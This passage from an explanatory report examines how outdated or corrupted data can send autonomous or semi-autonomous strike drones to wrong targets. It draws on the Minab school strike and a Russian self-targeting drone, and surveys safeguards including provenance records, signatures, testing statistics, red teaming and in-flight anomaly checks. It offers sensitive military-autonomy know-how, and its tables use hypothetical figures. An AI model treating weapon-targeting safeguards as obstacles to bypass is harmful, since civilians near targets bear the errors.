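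The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. Later images showed three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But people briefed on the Pentagon's inquiry told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed on data that still labelled the building as military. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, then used those data, which were about ten years out of date, to create the coordinates.

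The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database. CNN, as relayed by Straight Arrow News, reported that the targeting system flagged some Iranian records as outdated, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

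American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Free Press Journal reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such specialist reviewed the school. Some staff also expected Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, but the note that contradicted the target data never reached it, so it could hardly have detected the conflict. Zee News says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack. The claim that people relied on it too much could still be true, because they may have skipped a check they thought the software was doing.

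The reports attribute the strike to old target data, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of outlets suggests. Reuters (2026) had two sources of its own for this explanation, and most of the other accounts also rely on anonymous people, many of them familiar with the same Pentagon inquiry. Satellite images separately show that the building had become a school long before the strike. Some details don't fit together well. The Free Press Journal repeats a claim that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school, yet it also says images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures.

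The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October 2026. Officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Old target data are the best-supported explanation for the strike, but it is less certain who could have corrected the data and why nobody did.

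People chose this target, and they had working databases, colleagues to call and time before launch. More contact with the missiles would have helped only if someone had used it to question the target's label. A semi-autonomous drone given the same target would have carried the same error. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

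An independent check of the site would probably have caught the mistake. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that the first images and intelligence a targeting officer receives are only a starting point. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times suggested that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Public maps also contain errors, but their labels don't come from a military database.

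Palantir, which makes Maven, has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. This could be very useful if the function can read separate notes like the one from 2019, but if it has access only to the main database, it will find the same wrong label again.

### The filling station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The Russian drone that killed three people at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia is a closer match to the subject, because it apparently attacked with no operator in contact. Meduza reports that Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, and that Russia was launching such drones in waves. The drone had no antenna, so it was isolated from the start and had no control link for Ukraine to jam.

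Jamming may still explain the design. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian intelligence thought that another Russian drone, the V2U, compared its camera view with stored terrain photos to rely less on satellite navigation, which Ukrainian jammers had disrupted.

Investigators say they found terrain images and target types in the Zaporizhzhia drone. These are evidence that it relied on onboard data, but not that the data were corrupted or even wrong. The drone reached the chosen filling station, so its route and images were good enough to get it there. A stored map without the neighbouring building's height could have caused the crash, but so could a poor obstacle-avoidance program or a steering fault, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

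A pilot with working video could have seen the people at the filling station and turned away. The pilot could also have steered round the building and still hit the propane tanks, which might not have saved anyone, since people had chosen a civilian filling station as the target. Rzeczpospolita reports that one of the victims, 19-year-old Tetiana Bubynets, tried to run as the drone came towards her. Nothing in the published findings indicates that the software would have called off the strike because she was there.

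The investigators' account also describes a drone that chose its own final target, so it is a poor guide to semi-autonomous weapons whose pilots have marked a vehicle. According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that, if the findings hold, this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

If the six drones carried the same images and target list, which is plausible but unreported, a mistake in either could have affected all six. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said the Russians were looking for errors and would correct them. Without recordings, they would have to infer what went wrong from where each drone exploded.

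### Pilots under jamming make mistakes too

Without self-targeting software, a pilot often has to steer by poor video. Under jamming, the picture may freeze or break up in the last seconds, and the pilot may dive at a shape he takes for the truck he saw a moment earlier. People can also choose the wrong building without any jamming, as they did in Belgrade and Minab. Developers argue that self-targeting drones can identify the objects they were trained on more precisely than a remote pilot can in battle, according to International Business Times. The developers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and correctly recognising a tanker, as the detector over the dairy did, is only part of the job.

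According to Rzeczpospolita, supporters of military AI also argue that a drone can reassess the scene just before impact, while an artillery shell or unguided bomb can't change course once fired or dropped. This is an advantage if the new assessment uses new evidence. In the dairy example, the drone would use the same false position and get the same answer. Shells also tend to miss at random around the aim point, whereas a drone with a wrong position can seek out a look-alike and hit it accurately. But a small drone that hits the right vehicle may kill far fewer bystanders than a salvo of shells aimed at the same vehicle.

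A fair comparison would give pilots and software the same targets, jamming and information before launch. It would also have to count the right outcomes. In a hypothetical test, each group makes 100 attacks.

| | Pilots under jamming | Software after a lost link |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the intended target | 15 | 75 |
| Hit a wrong target | 2 | 5 |
| Crashed without hitting a target | 83 | 20 |
| Wrong strikes per 100 launches | 2 | 5 |
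| Wrong strikes per 100 intended targets hit | 13 | 7 |

The pilots make fewer wrong strikes than the software per launch, but more per target destroyed. To hit 75 intended targets, they would need 500 launches and would make 10 wrong strikes, compared with 5 for the software. They would also crash 415 armed drones, some of them perhaps in villages. But a commander with a more effective weapon may order more attacks instead of stopping at 75 targets, and then the rate per launch matters more. The CSIS success rates don't count wrong targets, so they can't show which is safer.

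The comparison should also include the worst days, since an average hides common-mode failures, where one fault affects many drones at once. Twenty pilots can all receive the same wrong briefing, but each one who still has video gets a separate chance to notice the error, while twenty isolated drones with the same faulty file may have no such chance. Pilots lose this advantage without video, so a trial has to record which links each side had and for how long.

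Comparing rare error rates requires large trials. Researchers would need about 2,300 independent attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a wrong-strike rate of 1% from one of 2% at the usual 5% significance level. If a shared mission file determines the result for 20 drones, those 20 flights count as one observation, so the software group would need about 2,300 separately prepared files.

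Combat could supply those numbers, but only if someone found out what each drone hit. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said no civilians had died in Ukraine's tests of self-targeting drones in occupied Crimea, according to Rzeczpospolita. If a drone sends back no video from behind enemy lines, its operators have little direct evidence for such a claim.

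## Checking and testing the data before launch

Many of the errors that could send an isolated drone to the wrong building are in its files before takeoff, so the best chance to find them is on the ground. The most relevant public guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cyber defence agency CISA, and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It applies to any organisation that uses AI, including defence contractors, and has no rules specific to aircraft.

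### Records of origin

A record of origin shows where and when each piece of data was obtained and who has changed it since. The NSA recommends keeping this record in a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't change old ones without being detected.

If a record of where the data came from lists both the soldier's position and the target's, it would show when a soldier has given his own location as the target's, because the two would be identical. The record can also show that two apparently separate maps come from the same satellite survey. If an informant turns out to have lied, planners can use the record to find every mission file that used his reports.

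A complete record can still contain false information. According to the guidance, content credentials, which are signed histories attached to images and other media, can't by themselves show whether the content is "true". Someone also has to read the record, and the 2019 note about changes at the Minab school reportedly never reached the main targeting database.

### Independent review of coordinates and labels

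A reviewer who is told that a point on a map is a depot will be inclined to agree. It is safer to have a second person locate the depot from a different source without seeing the first answer.

Suppose 1 in 100 coordinates is wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors. Then 1 in 1,000 coordinates is wrong but approved. If half the errors come from a source the reviewer also uses, the reviewer misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so the figure rises to 0.55%, or about 1 in 180.

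Two people can also check the labels on training images separately, and the overlap between the errors they find gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one finds 40 wrong labels, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second person found 24 of the first person's 40, or 60%, so the second person's 30 are probably about 60% of all the errors, or about 50 in total. Together they found 46, so about four remain. This estimate assumes the reviewers make independent mistakes, so it leaves out any they share, such as the rule about olive-green vans.

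Review can also catch some data poisoning. The NSA recommends software that removes statistically unusual examples before training. This could make a battlefield model worse, because the first correctly labelled picture of a tank under a new kind of cage is also unusual, and it is useful for training. Sending unusual pictures to a person for review would be better than deleting them automatically.

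### Version control

A version control system keeps every version of a file and records who changed what, so a crew can tell which version is current and go back to an earlier one if a new one is faulty. This catches mistakes such as loading last week's no-strike list.

Version control can catch files that are correct separately but wrong together. A recognition network typically outputs a class number, and a separate list turns the number into a name. If class 3 was "tank" in the old list but is "bus" in the new one, a drone with the new network and the old list will label buses as tanks. A manifest, which lists the exact versions that belong together, prevents this mix-up. Version control doesn't detect errors in the newest version or changes on the battlefield since that version was approved.

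### Checksums and digital signatures

A checksum is a short number that software calculates from a file before and after copying it. In the earlier example, a faulty transfer changed the latitude 48.51 to 48.57. The original digits add up to 18 and the copied digits to 24, so comparing the sums reveals the error. Simple addition would miss a change to 48.15, which also gives 18, so practical checksums take the order of the digits into account. With a 32-bit checksum, random damage has roughly a 1 in 4 billion chance of going unnoticed.

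A checksum is a poor defence against tampering, because someone who alters the file can calculate a new checksum for it. A cryptographic hash is a longer checksum, designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same value. But the hash doesn't help if whoever alters the file can also replace the stored hash.

Digital signatures deal with this. The planner's computer calculates the file's hash and combines it with a secret private key to produce a signature. The drone uses a matching public key to check that the signature fits the file. An enemy who captures the drone can read the public key but can't use it to sign new files. (He can still read the maps and target list unless the crew encrypted them, since signing doesn't hide anything.)

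A signature proves that a file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but it doesn't prove that the data is correct. If a planner signs coordinates that are ten years out of date, the drone will accept them. A thief with the private key can sign anything, and *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of research on autonomous weapons, lists secure storage of that key among the difficulties. An old file's signature also stays valid, so the signed part should include an edition number and an expiry time.

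### Checking the loaded aircraft

After the files are loaded, the drone's computer can read them back from storage, recalculate their hashes and compare them with the signed manifest. This catches failed copies, files corrupted by a worn memory card and drones that the crew forgot to update. If somebody has altered the checking program, its result can't be trusted, so designers should keep that program in memory that ordinary updates can't overwrite.

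An intact file from another mission can still pass a check for corruption, so the crew should have the drone display its target, boundaries and time limits, and compare them with the written order. Preferably, one person reads aloud while another checks. This won't help if the order contains the wrong target.

Developers often compress a recognition model to fit a small computer, so the model needs a further check. DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on testing AI systems, tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model. A crew can run a few stored pictures with known answers through the model on the drone itself. If a picture of a tank scored 0.95 in the laboratory but scores 0.40 on the drone, something went wrong between the laboratory and the drone, even if the compressed file's hash is correct.

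### Simulation and replayed flights

The manual also requires a separate set of test data that testers never share with the developers. It must have no examples in common with the training data, must include unfamiliar cases and should grow over time. Withholding this data makes it harder for developers to tune the software to the test, but the test can't expose labelling errors that both sets share.

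In a simulator, testers can fly the same attack a thousand times and change one thing each time. They can shift the map by 200 m, delete a school from the no-strike list or put a milk tanker beside the target, then see whether the drone attacks. They have to introduce such errors deliberately, because if the simulator draws the ground from the same map that the drone carries, no run will reveal that the map is shifted.

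In replay testing, developers feed the new software camera images and sensor readings from real flights and compare its output with what was actually there. The recordings include real snow and motion blur, but they don't change in response to the software's decisions. If the new software would have turned left where the original drone flew straight on, the next image still shows the view straight ahead. Replay is therefore good for checking recognition and map matching but poor for checking the final dive.

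### Jamming ranges

Testing under real jamming requires permission to interfere with radio signals that other people use. In the United States, according to C4ISRNET, organisers need approval under the rules of the Pentagon, the aviation regulator and the communications regulator, plus a further waiver to test drones beyond the operator's sight outside a military site. Many military ranges lack the equipment, and large programmes fill the best ranges. The Defense Innovation Unit first wanted to hold its 2025 trial in Ukraine, but official approval looked unlikely. It chose Alaska partly because few people live close enough for the jamming to disrupt their signals.

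Before that trial, a 2021 report from the US National Academies, quoted in the article, had already found that most Pentagon tests used old threat systems instead of modern jammers that software can reconfigure. Troops in Alaska also found that their equipment was unsuited to attacking the control links, so the second day focused on satellite navigation.

The Pentagon has since tested far more drones in its Drone Dominance Program, which plans to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027. In the first competition, Gauntlet 1, the long-range missions had no jamming, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. A fibre-optic drone scored 99.3, close to perfect, but a pilot can still control such a drone while its cable is intact, so its score is little evidence of how well software works without a pilot.

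*Gauntlet Phase II* (Inside Unmanned Systems) reports that the second Gauntlet competition was due to include continuous electronic warfare. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports 1,858 flights by 23 types of drone. All 11 types that flew the long-distance test reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones had reached 10 km in Gauntlet 1. The published results do not include a count of strikes on wrong targets.

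### SABER and deliberate attacks

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to build one for battlefield AI through a two-year programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most published attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. These attacks may work much less well in the field. According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, the operational risks "remain largely unknown".

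Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that security work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. The plan begins with four months of preparation and nine months of exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, which the team then repeats against drones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much an attacker's knowledge matters, and must consider both the colour and the thermal camera on the drone.

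SABER does not appear to have published any results. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract for physical attack techniques and field tests, so much of the work may still need to be done.

If a red team gets a tampered mission file past a ground crew, the crew's checks can miss tampering, but a failed attempt won't prove the checks are sound, because a more skilled enemy might still succeed. The red team's success rate also won't give the failure rate in combat, because the team deliberately picks the hardest cases.

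### What 300 trials without a failure can show

If a drone has a probability p of failing on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n

A drone that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 trials without a failure with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Passing all 300 therefore supports a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. After n trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If one trial fails, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 trials instead of about 300.

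The second Gauntlet averaged about 81 flights per type of drone. If one type had made no wrong strikes, 81 flights would still support only the claim that its rate of wrong strikes was below 3.6%. Even a 1% rate could mean 100 wrong strikes in 10,000 attacks by a large fleet.

The limit applies only to the conditions in the trials. If 294 of the 300 flights were over bare ground and six were over snow, the six flights support only the claim that the failure rate over snow is below 39%. A unit that flies mostly over snow should not rely on the 1% figure.

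The trials must also be independent, so 300 flights with one map count as only one test of that map. This matters especially for the mission file, since planners write a new one for each flight. Earlier flights can't confirm that the coordinates in a new file are right, but they can show how often planners produce bad files, only if planners prepare a separate file for each trial in the usual way and under the usual time pressure.

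### Why retraining requires retesting

Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so teaching it to recognise a new tank can also change how it classifies buses. The Pentagon's manual notes that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. NSA calls for new verification each time new data enter a model.

An update can improve a model's overall accuracy while making the drone more dangerous to civilians. Suppose the old model finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 0.2% of civilian ones as military, while the new model finds 95% but wrongly marks 1%. On a test set of 100 military and 100 civilian vehicles, accuracy rises from 94.9% to 97%. On the earlier road with 5 military and 200 civilian vehicles, the share of vehicles marked as military that really are military falls from 92% to 70%. Testers therefore need to compare the two models' results separately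 for military and civilian vehicles, and with a realistic mix of traffic.

Fully retesting every new model soon becomes impractical. If developers released a new model every week and flew 300 trials for each, they would need 15,600 flights a year. At 20 flights a day, testing one model would take 15 days, and two newer models would be out before it finished.

Testers can do most of the work on a computer. They can run the old and new models on the same 10,000 images and examine those where the answers differ, perhaps a few dozen. They can then replay recorded flights and fly a small number of live trials. Pilots can also carry the new model on ordinary missions without letting it control the drone, so that developers can compare its choices with the pilots'. These shortcuts find new errors quickly, but they can't establish each week that the failure rate is low. The old model's 300 clean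 flights are some evidence about the new one, though nobody knows how much.

### Fast updates or thorough tests

The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons requires tests after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. It also requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data. These requirements compete for time, because retesting delays the use of the reprogrammed software.

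The case for speed is that delay also causes errors. Suppose a model attacks the wrong target 2% of the time while its training data match the battlefield and 10% once they don't, and that the match lasts 13 weeks on average. Under the exponential ageing model described earlier, its expected error rate is 2.6% if it reaches the front one week after its data were current, and 6.8% if testing delays it to 12 weeks. Frequent field trials also expose problems that nobody anticipated in the laboratory. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the Alaska trial, told C4ISRNET that engineers need to work alongside soldiers and test in the field "all the time".

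The argument for longer testing is that a hurried update can contain a serious fault. Suppose such a fault makes half of all attacks go wrong and the longer tests would always catch it. The fast schedule then has the lower average error rate only if fewer than about 9% of its updates contain the fault. At 9%, the two schedules have the same average, but with weekly updates the fast one has a bad week about every 11 weeks, when every drone with the new model has the same fault. Commanders could reasonably accept a somewhat higher average to avoid such weeks, and civilians near the targets have even more reason to want that.

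The best compromise is probably to let what an update does determine how quickly it goes out. An addition to the no-strike list or an earlier expiry time can go out within minutes, once it has been signed and quickly checked, because a mistake usually means only that the drone doesn't attack a valid target. New coordinates need an independent review, which may take an hour. A retrained model, or any change that lets the drone attack something it would have left alone before, should wait for comparison tests and then go to a few drones before the rest.

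## Detecting bad data during flight

After a drone loses its link, nobody can compare its files with the planner's original or with the ground below, but its software can still look for contradictions. If two sources give different positions for the drone, at least one is wrong. Software can't detect bad data this way if they contradict nothing, so the value of a check depends mostly on what it compares the data with.

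### Comparing position sources

Consider again the drone whose stored images were all 200 m too far east, so that it took a dairy for a depot. The outlier test in its navigation filter did not help, because the earlier fixes came from the same shifted images. Suppose the drone also measures ground heights and matches them to a terrain map from a separate survey. If the typical east-west error is 10 m for image matching and 50 m for terrain matching, the typical difference between the two should be

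√(10² + 50²) ≈ 51 m

The two positions are about 200 m apart, almost four times the expected distance. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 11,000 comparisons.

When two maps disagree, the gap between them doesn't show which is wrong, but a third source can break the tie. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of cyberattacks on unmanned vehicles by Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh, describes recent work that combines satellite navigation with inertial sensors, cameras, radar and signals from mobile phone networks. But a majority can be wrong if its sources share a fault, as when two image maps made from the same shifted survey outvote a correct terrain map.

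| Source | Fault it can expose | When it is little use |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | A sudden jump in the map position | After a long gap, when their own error exceeds the jump |
| Camera motion between frames | A false speed | Over water or unbroken snow |
| Ground heights | Shifted reference images | Over flat ground |
| Radio signals from known transmitters | A shift in either map | When jammed or spoofed, or if the stored transmitter positions are wrong |

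A good time to test the map is before jamming starts, while the drone is over friendly ground with good satellite reception. The drone can match its first few images and compare the results with its satellite position. If the whole image set is off by 200 m, the error shows up within minutes, while the operator can still recall the drone. This test would miss a shift that affects only the images near the target.

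The same comparison can expose spoofing, although *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) notes that a false signal that drifts slowly may not set off the alarm.

### Faulty sensors

*UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) describes two sensor faults that earlier researchers found especially hard to catch: a stuck sensor, which keeps giving the same reading, and a drifting one, whose readings gradually move away from the true value. A barometer stuck at 100 m looks healthy in level flight at that height. The fault shows only when the drone climbs and the other sensors register the climb. *TGTV* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that treat each sensor separately, because they raise more false alarms and miss anomalies that involve several sensors.

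Kabaoglu and Sariel note that it may take hundreds of flights to encounter one natural anomaly, so many researchers add artificial faults to simulated data. Their own collection contains 1,396 real flights, both normal and anomalous, with no artificial faults. The flights total just over 52 hours but average only a little more than two minutes each, so they can't show how a sensor drifts over an eight-hour mission. Kabaoglu and Sariel also point out that navigation filters rely on a stated accuracy for each sensor, but that manufacturers often publish only an average figure or none at all.

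Published detection rates show how expensive it is to catch nearly everything. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) tested ways of detecting damaged propeller blades. Its best method had these false-alarm rates:

| Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20.4% |
| 90% | 46.0% |
| 95% | 69.4% |

An older method, which adds up small deviations over time, had 55.1% false alarms at the 80% setting. The paper also reports detecting 81% of the smaller damage and 93% of the larger with 5% false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the table unless the second test was easier. Any alarm with an adjustable threshold, including one for bad data rather than chipped blades, involves the same trade-off between catching more faults and raising fewer false alarms. If the 80% setting applied to whole flights and one flight in 100 had a damaged blade, only about 4% of the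 alarms would be genuine.

Longer flights produce more false alarms. A drone that runs one check a second for eight hours makes 28,800 checks, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 29 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 5%, the rate would have to be about 1 in 560,000, assuming the checks are independent. Designers can require a disagreement to last ten seconds before it counts, which filters out brief glitches but delays every real alarm.

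Computing power seems to be a smaller obstacle. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) describes a detector that detects faults from sound and runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer with 8 GB of memory. It processes each two-second recording in about 20 milliseconds. Most of the delay therefore comes from the recording itself, during which a drone at 100 km/h covers 56 m.

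### Plausibility checks

Cummings distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from sensory input, from top-down reasoning, in which expectations shape what a person perceives. She argues that learned image recognition does only bottom-up reasoning. Plausibility checks are hand-written rules that add a little top-down reasoning.

Some rules check whether the drone could have flown fast enough to match its position data. If a drone with a top speed of 40 m/s records two map fixes 900 m and ten seconds apart, at least one fix is wrong, because it would have had to fly at 90 m/s. Kabaoglu and Sariel complain that much existing research checks only the vehicle's current state, not whether it could have reached that state in the time available. A similar rule can catch a target lock that jumps 60 m between frames, but not one that jumps to a van coming out from behind the trees just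 where the lorry should have been.

A size check multiplies a vehicle's length in pixels by the ground distance each pixel covers. For the camera described earlier, a pixel covers about 0.27 m at a range of 300 m, so a vehicle 26 pixels long measures 7 m, about right for a tank's hull. One 60 pixels long measures 16 m, which is too long for a tank even with its gun pointing forward.

This works only if the range is right, and the drone may calculate it from stored ground heights. If someone has skipped the 30 m height conversion that some terrain files need, a drone 100 m above the ground calculates a range of 130 m. Objects directly below then seem 30% longer, so a 5.4 m van measures 7 m. A laser altimeter would avoid this problem because it measures the distance directly.

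Rules about place compare a detection with its surroundings. If the drone detects a tank in a lake, either the label or the position is wrong. At the dairy, a rule that tankers belong near roads would have accepted the milk tanker. A stored picture of the depot, with its fence and guard posts, would have been more useful, because the dairy would not have matched it. All such rules also reject some real targets. For example, a tank on a transporter can travel at 80 km/h, and the two together can be far too long for a tank.

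### Comparing visible and thermal images

A visible-light camera records shape and colour, while a thermal camera records heat. A drone with both can check whether the same object appears in the same place in both images. A lorry painted on a flat sheet may look real in the visible-light image but show no engine heat in the thermal one.

Sensors can also disagree when none of their data is corrupted. During thermal crossover, which often happens around dawn and dusk, a vehicle and the ground behind it reach the same temperature, and the vehicle disappears from the thermal image. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) includes thermal crossover and moving background clutter among its test conditions for thermal detectors.

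Adding a thermal camera would not have prevented the attack on the dairy, because a milk tanker's engine gets as hot as a fuel tanker's. Both cameras would correctly have shown a tanker.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another approach is to measure how closely an image resembles the training data. The simplest method flags an image when the network's highest class score is low. Others flag an image when the values it produces inside the network are far from those typical of training images.

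Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested six such methods in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained networks to classify scenes in one collection of aerial photographs, then tested them on pictures of the same kinds of scene from a different collection. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, the six methods would pick out the unfamiliar one 71 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

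With a threshold set for 95% true positives, the false-positive rate was 83 to 88%. If a positive means an unfamiliar image, a drone that caught 95% of the unfamiliar scenes would also reject at least 83% of the familiar ones. (Some researchers count the other way round. The methods would then let through at least 83% of the unfamiliar images, which is no better.)

The methods took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image, but Almansour and Tonguz timed them on a Tesla T4, a data-centre graphics card, and left out the time the network needs. A camera taking 30 frames a second allows 33 milliseconds for each frame. If a drone's computer were ten times slower than the T4, the fastest method would take 1.5 milliseconds, and the slowest would take 37, too slow to check every frame.

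Testing images in batches worked better. Almansour and Tonguz compared batches of 16, 32 or 64 images with the training images, and detection generally improved as the batches grew. One statistical test had consistently high detection rates even with 16. However, their measure for batches counts detected shifts but not false alarms. Filling a batch would also be harder on a drone. It can record 64 frames in about two seconds, but those frames show almost the same scene, so they provide much less information than 64 separate images would.

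Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would be a poor way to catch mistakes. The smallest network labelled 84% of the unfamiliar images correctly, so rejecting all of them would discard more than five correct labels for every wrong one.

### Abstention

Abstention means that a system declines to decide or act when its evidence is too weak. Designers decide separately what the aircraft does instead. Suppose a drone's software makes 100 detections, 20 of them wrong, and the designer has it reject the 30 with the lowest confidence.

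If 15 of the 30 rejected detections are wrong, 5 of the remaining 70 are wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to 7%, but the drone loses 15 correct detections. If only 6 of the rejected detections are wrong, the drone loses 24 correct ones, and the error rate stays at 20% because 14 of the remaining 70 are wrong. Rejecting 30 detections at random would do as well on average. Rejection can fail this way when a model assigns high confidence to wrong detections, as the Air Force's missile detector apparently did when it estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

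An aviation experiment came closer to the second case. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find the runway in images of an aircraft's approach, then added three monitors that could reject an image. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits the system was designed for. The second compared the image's brightness, colour saturation, detail and number of edges with those of the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections.

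The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images.

| Per 100 images | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Third monitor only | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught nearly half the errors, but they rejected about 41 of every 100 images. Rejecting 41 at random would have caught about 8 errors. The third monitor alone gave almost the same error rate while rejecting only 11. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their framework, so better ones may well exist. They conclude that monitors like these still reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

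The first monitor has an extra problem on a jammed drone. In the experiment, it used the aircraft's true position, which Dario and colleagues assume would come from a satellite receiver or similar source. A drone without satellite signals would have to use its own position estimate, which may itself be the bad data.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, warn that it can be hard to detect when a system has reached the limits of the conditions it was built for. For example, when Dario and colleagues added a moderate blur like frosted glass in the runway tests, the network's errors rose to 39 per 100 images, and the second monitor caught only 6 of them.

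A single threshold can also make the drone switch back and forth. If it acts above a score of 0.80 and the score goes from 0.79 to 0.82 to 0.78, it will start an attack and abandon it within three frames. For this kind of instability, Larwood and colleagues suggest hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for starting and stopping. The drone might start only above 0.85 and stop only below 0.75.

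### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Dario and colleagues list among methods for estimating uncertainty, has the software give a set of labels instead of a single one. The set contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, whereas a confidence threshold doesn't guarantee how often the software will be wrong.

Developers set aside some labelled images that the network did not train on, called the calibration data. For each image they calculate

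s = 1 − (score of the correct class)

and sort the results from smallest to largest. The threshold is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of images and α is the share of misses they will accept. With 99 images and α = 10%, that is the 90th value.

Suppose the 90th value is 0.7. The software keeps every class that scores at least 0.3 for a new image. If "tank" scores 0.94, "lorry" 0.05 and "car" 0.01, the set contains only "tank". If the scores are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 in the same order, the set contains both "tank" and "lorry", and the drone can abstain.

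The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration images, its value of s is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set contains the correct class. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but a poor network produces larger sets, so the drone abstains more often.

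The ranking argument fails when conditions change. Suppose the correct class scored at least 0.3 in 90% of the summer images used to calibrate the network, but does so in only 60% of images taken in snow. In snow, the sets will then contain the right answer 60% of the time, while the software still reports 90%. They will never contain the right answer for a combine harvester if "harvester" isn't on the list of classes. Some versions adjust the threshold during use, but they usually need correct labels from the new conditions, and nobody can supply those to a jammed drone.

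Even in unchanged conditions, the 90% is an average over all images, and the drone acts on only some of them. Suppose 50 of 100 sets contain two labels, one of them correct, so the drone abstains. The other 50 contain a single label. If ten of those labels are wrong, 90 of the 100 sets still contain the correct label, but the drone is wrong 20% of the time when it acts.

### A second sensor trained on the same data

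The networks for thermal and visible-light cameras can't train on exactly the same pictures, but developers may film the same vehicles with both cameras at once and copy the labels from one set of pictures to the other. Both networks then learn the same mistakes.

In the earlier example of a road with 5 military and 200 civilian vehicles, a detector found 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly marked 2% of the civilian ones, so 53% of the vehicles it marked were military. A drone could use a second detector with the same rates and act only when both agree. If their false alarms are independent, both will wrongly mark only 0.04% of civilian vehicles, and 98% of the vehicles marked by both will be military. But if half of each detector's false alarms come from the same labelling mistake, both will wrongly mark about 1% of civilian vehicles, and only 67% of the vehicles marked by both will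 be military. In either case, the drone will find 81% of the military vehicles instead of 90%, assuming the two detectors miss them independently.

The second sensor adds some protection, mainly against faults that affect only one camera, such as glare or a dirty lens. It adds almost none against a wrong label or a civilian vehicle missing from both training sets.

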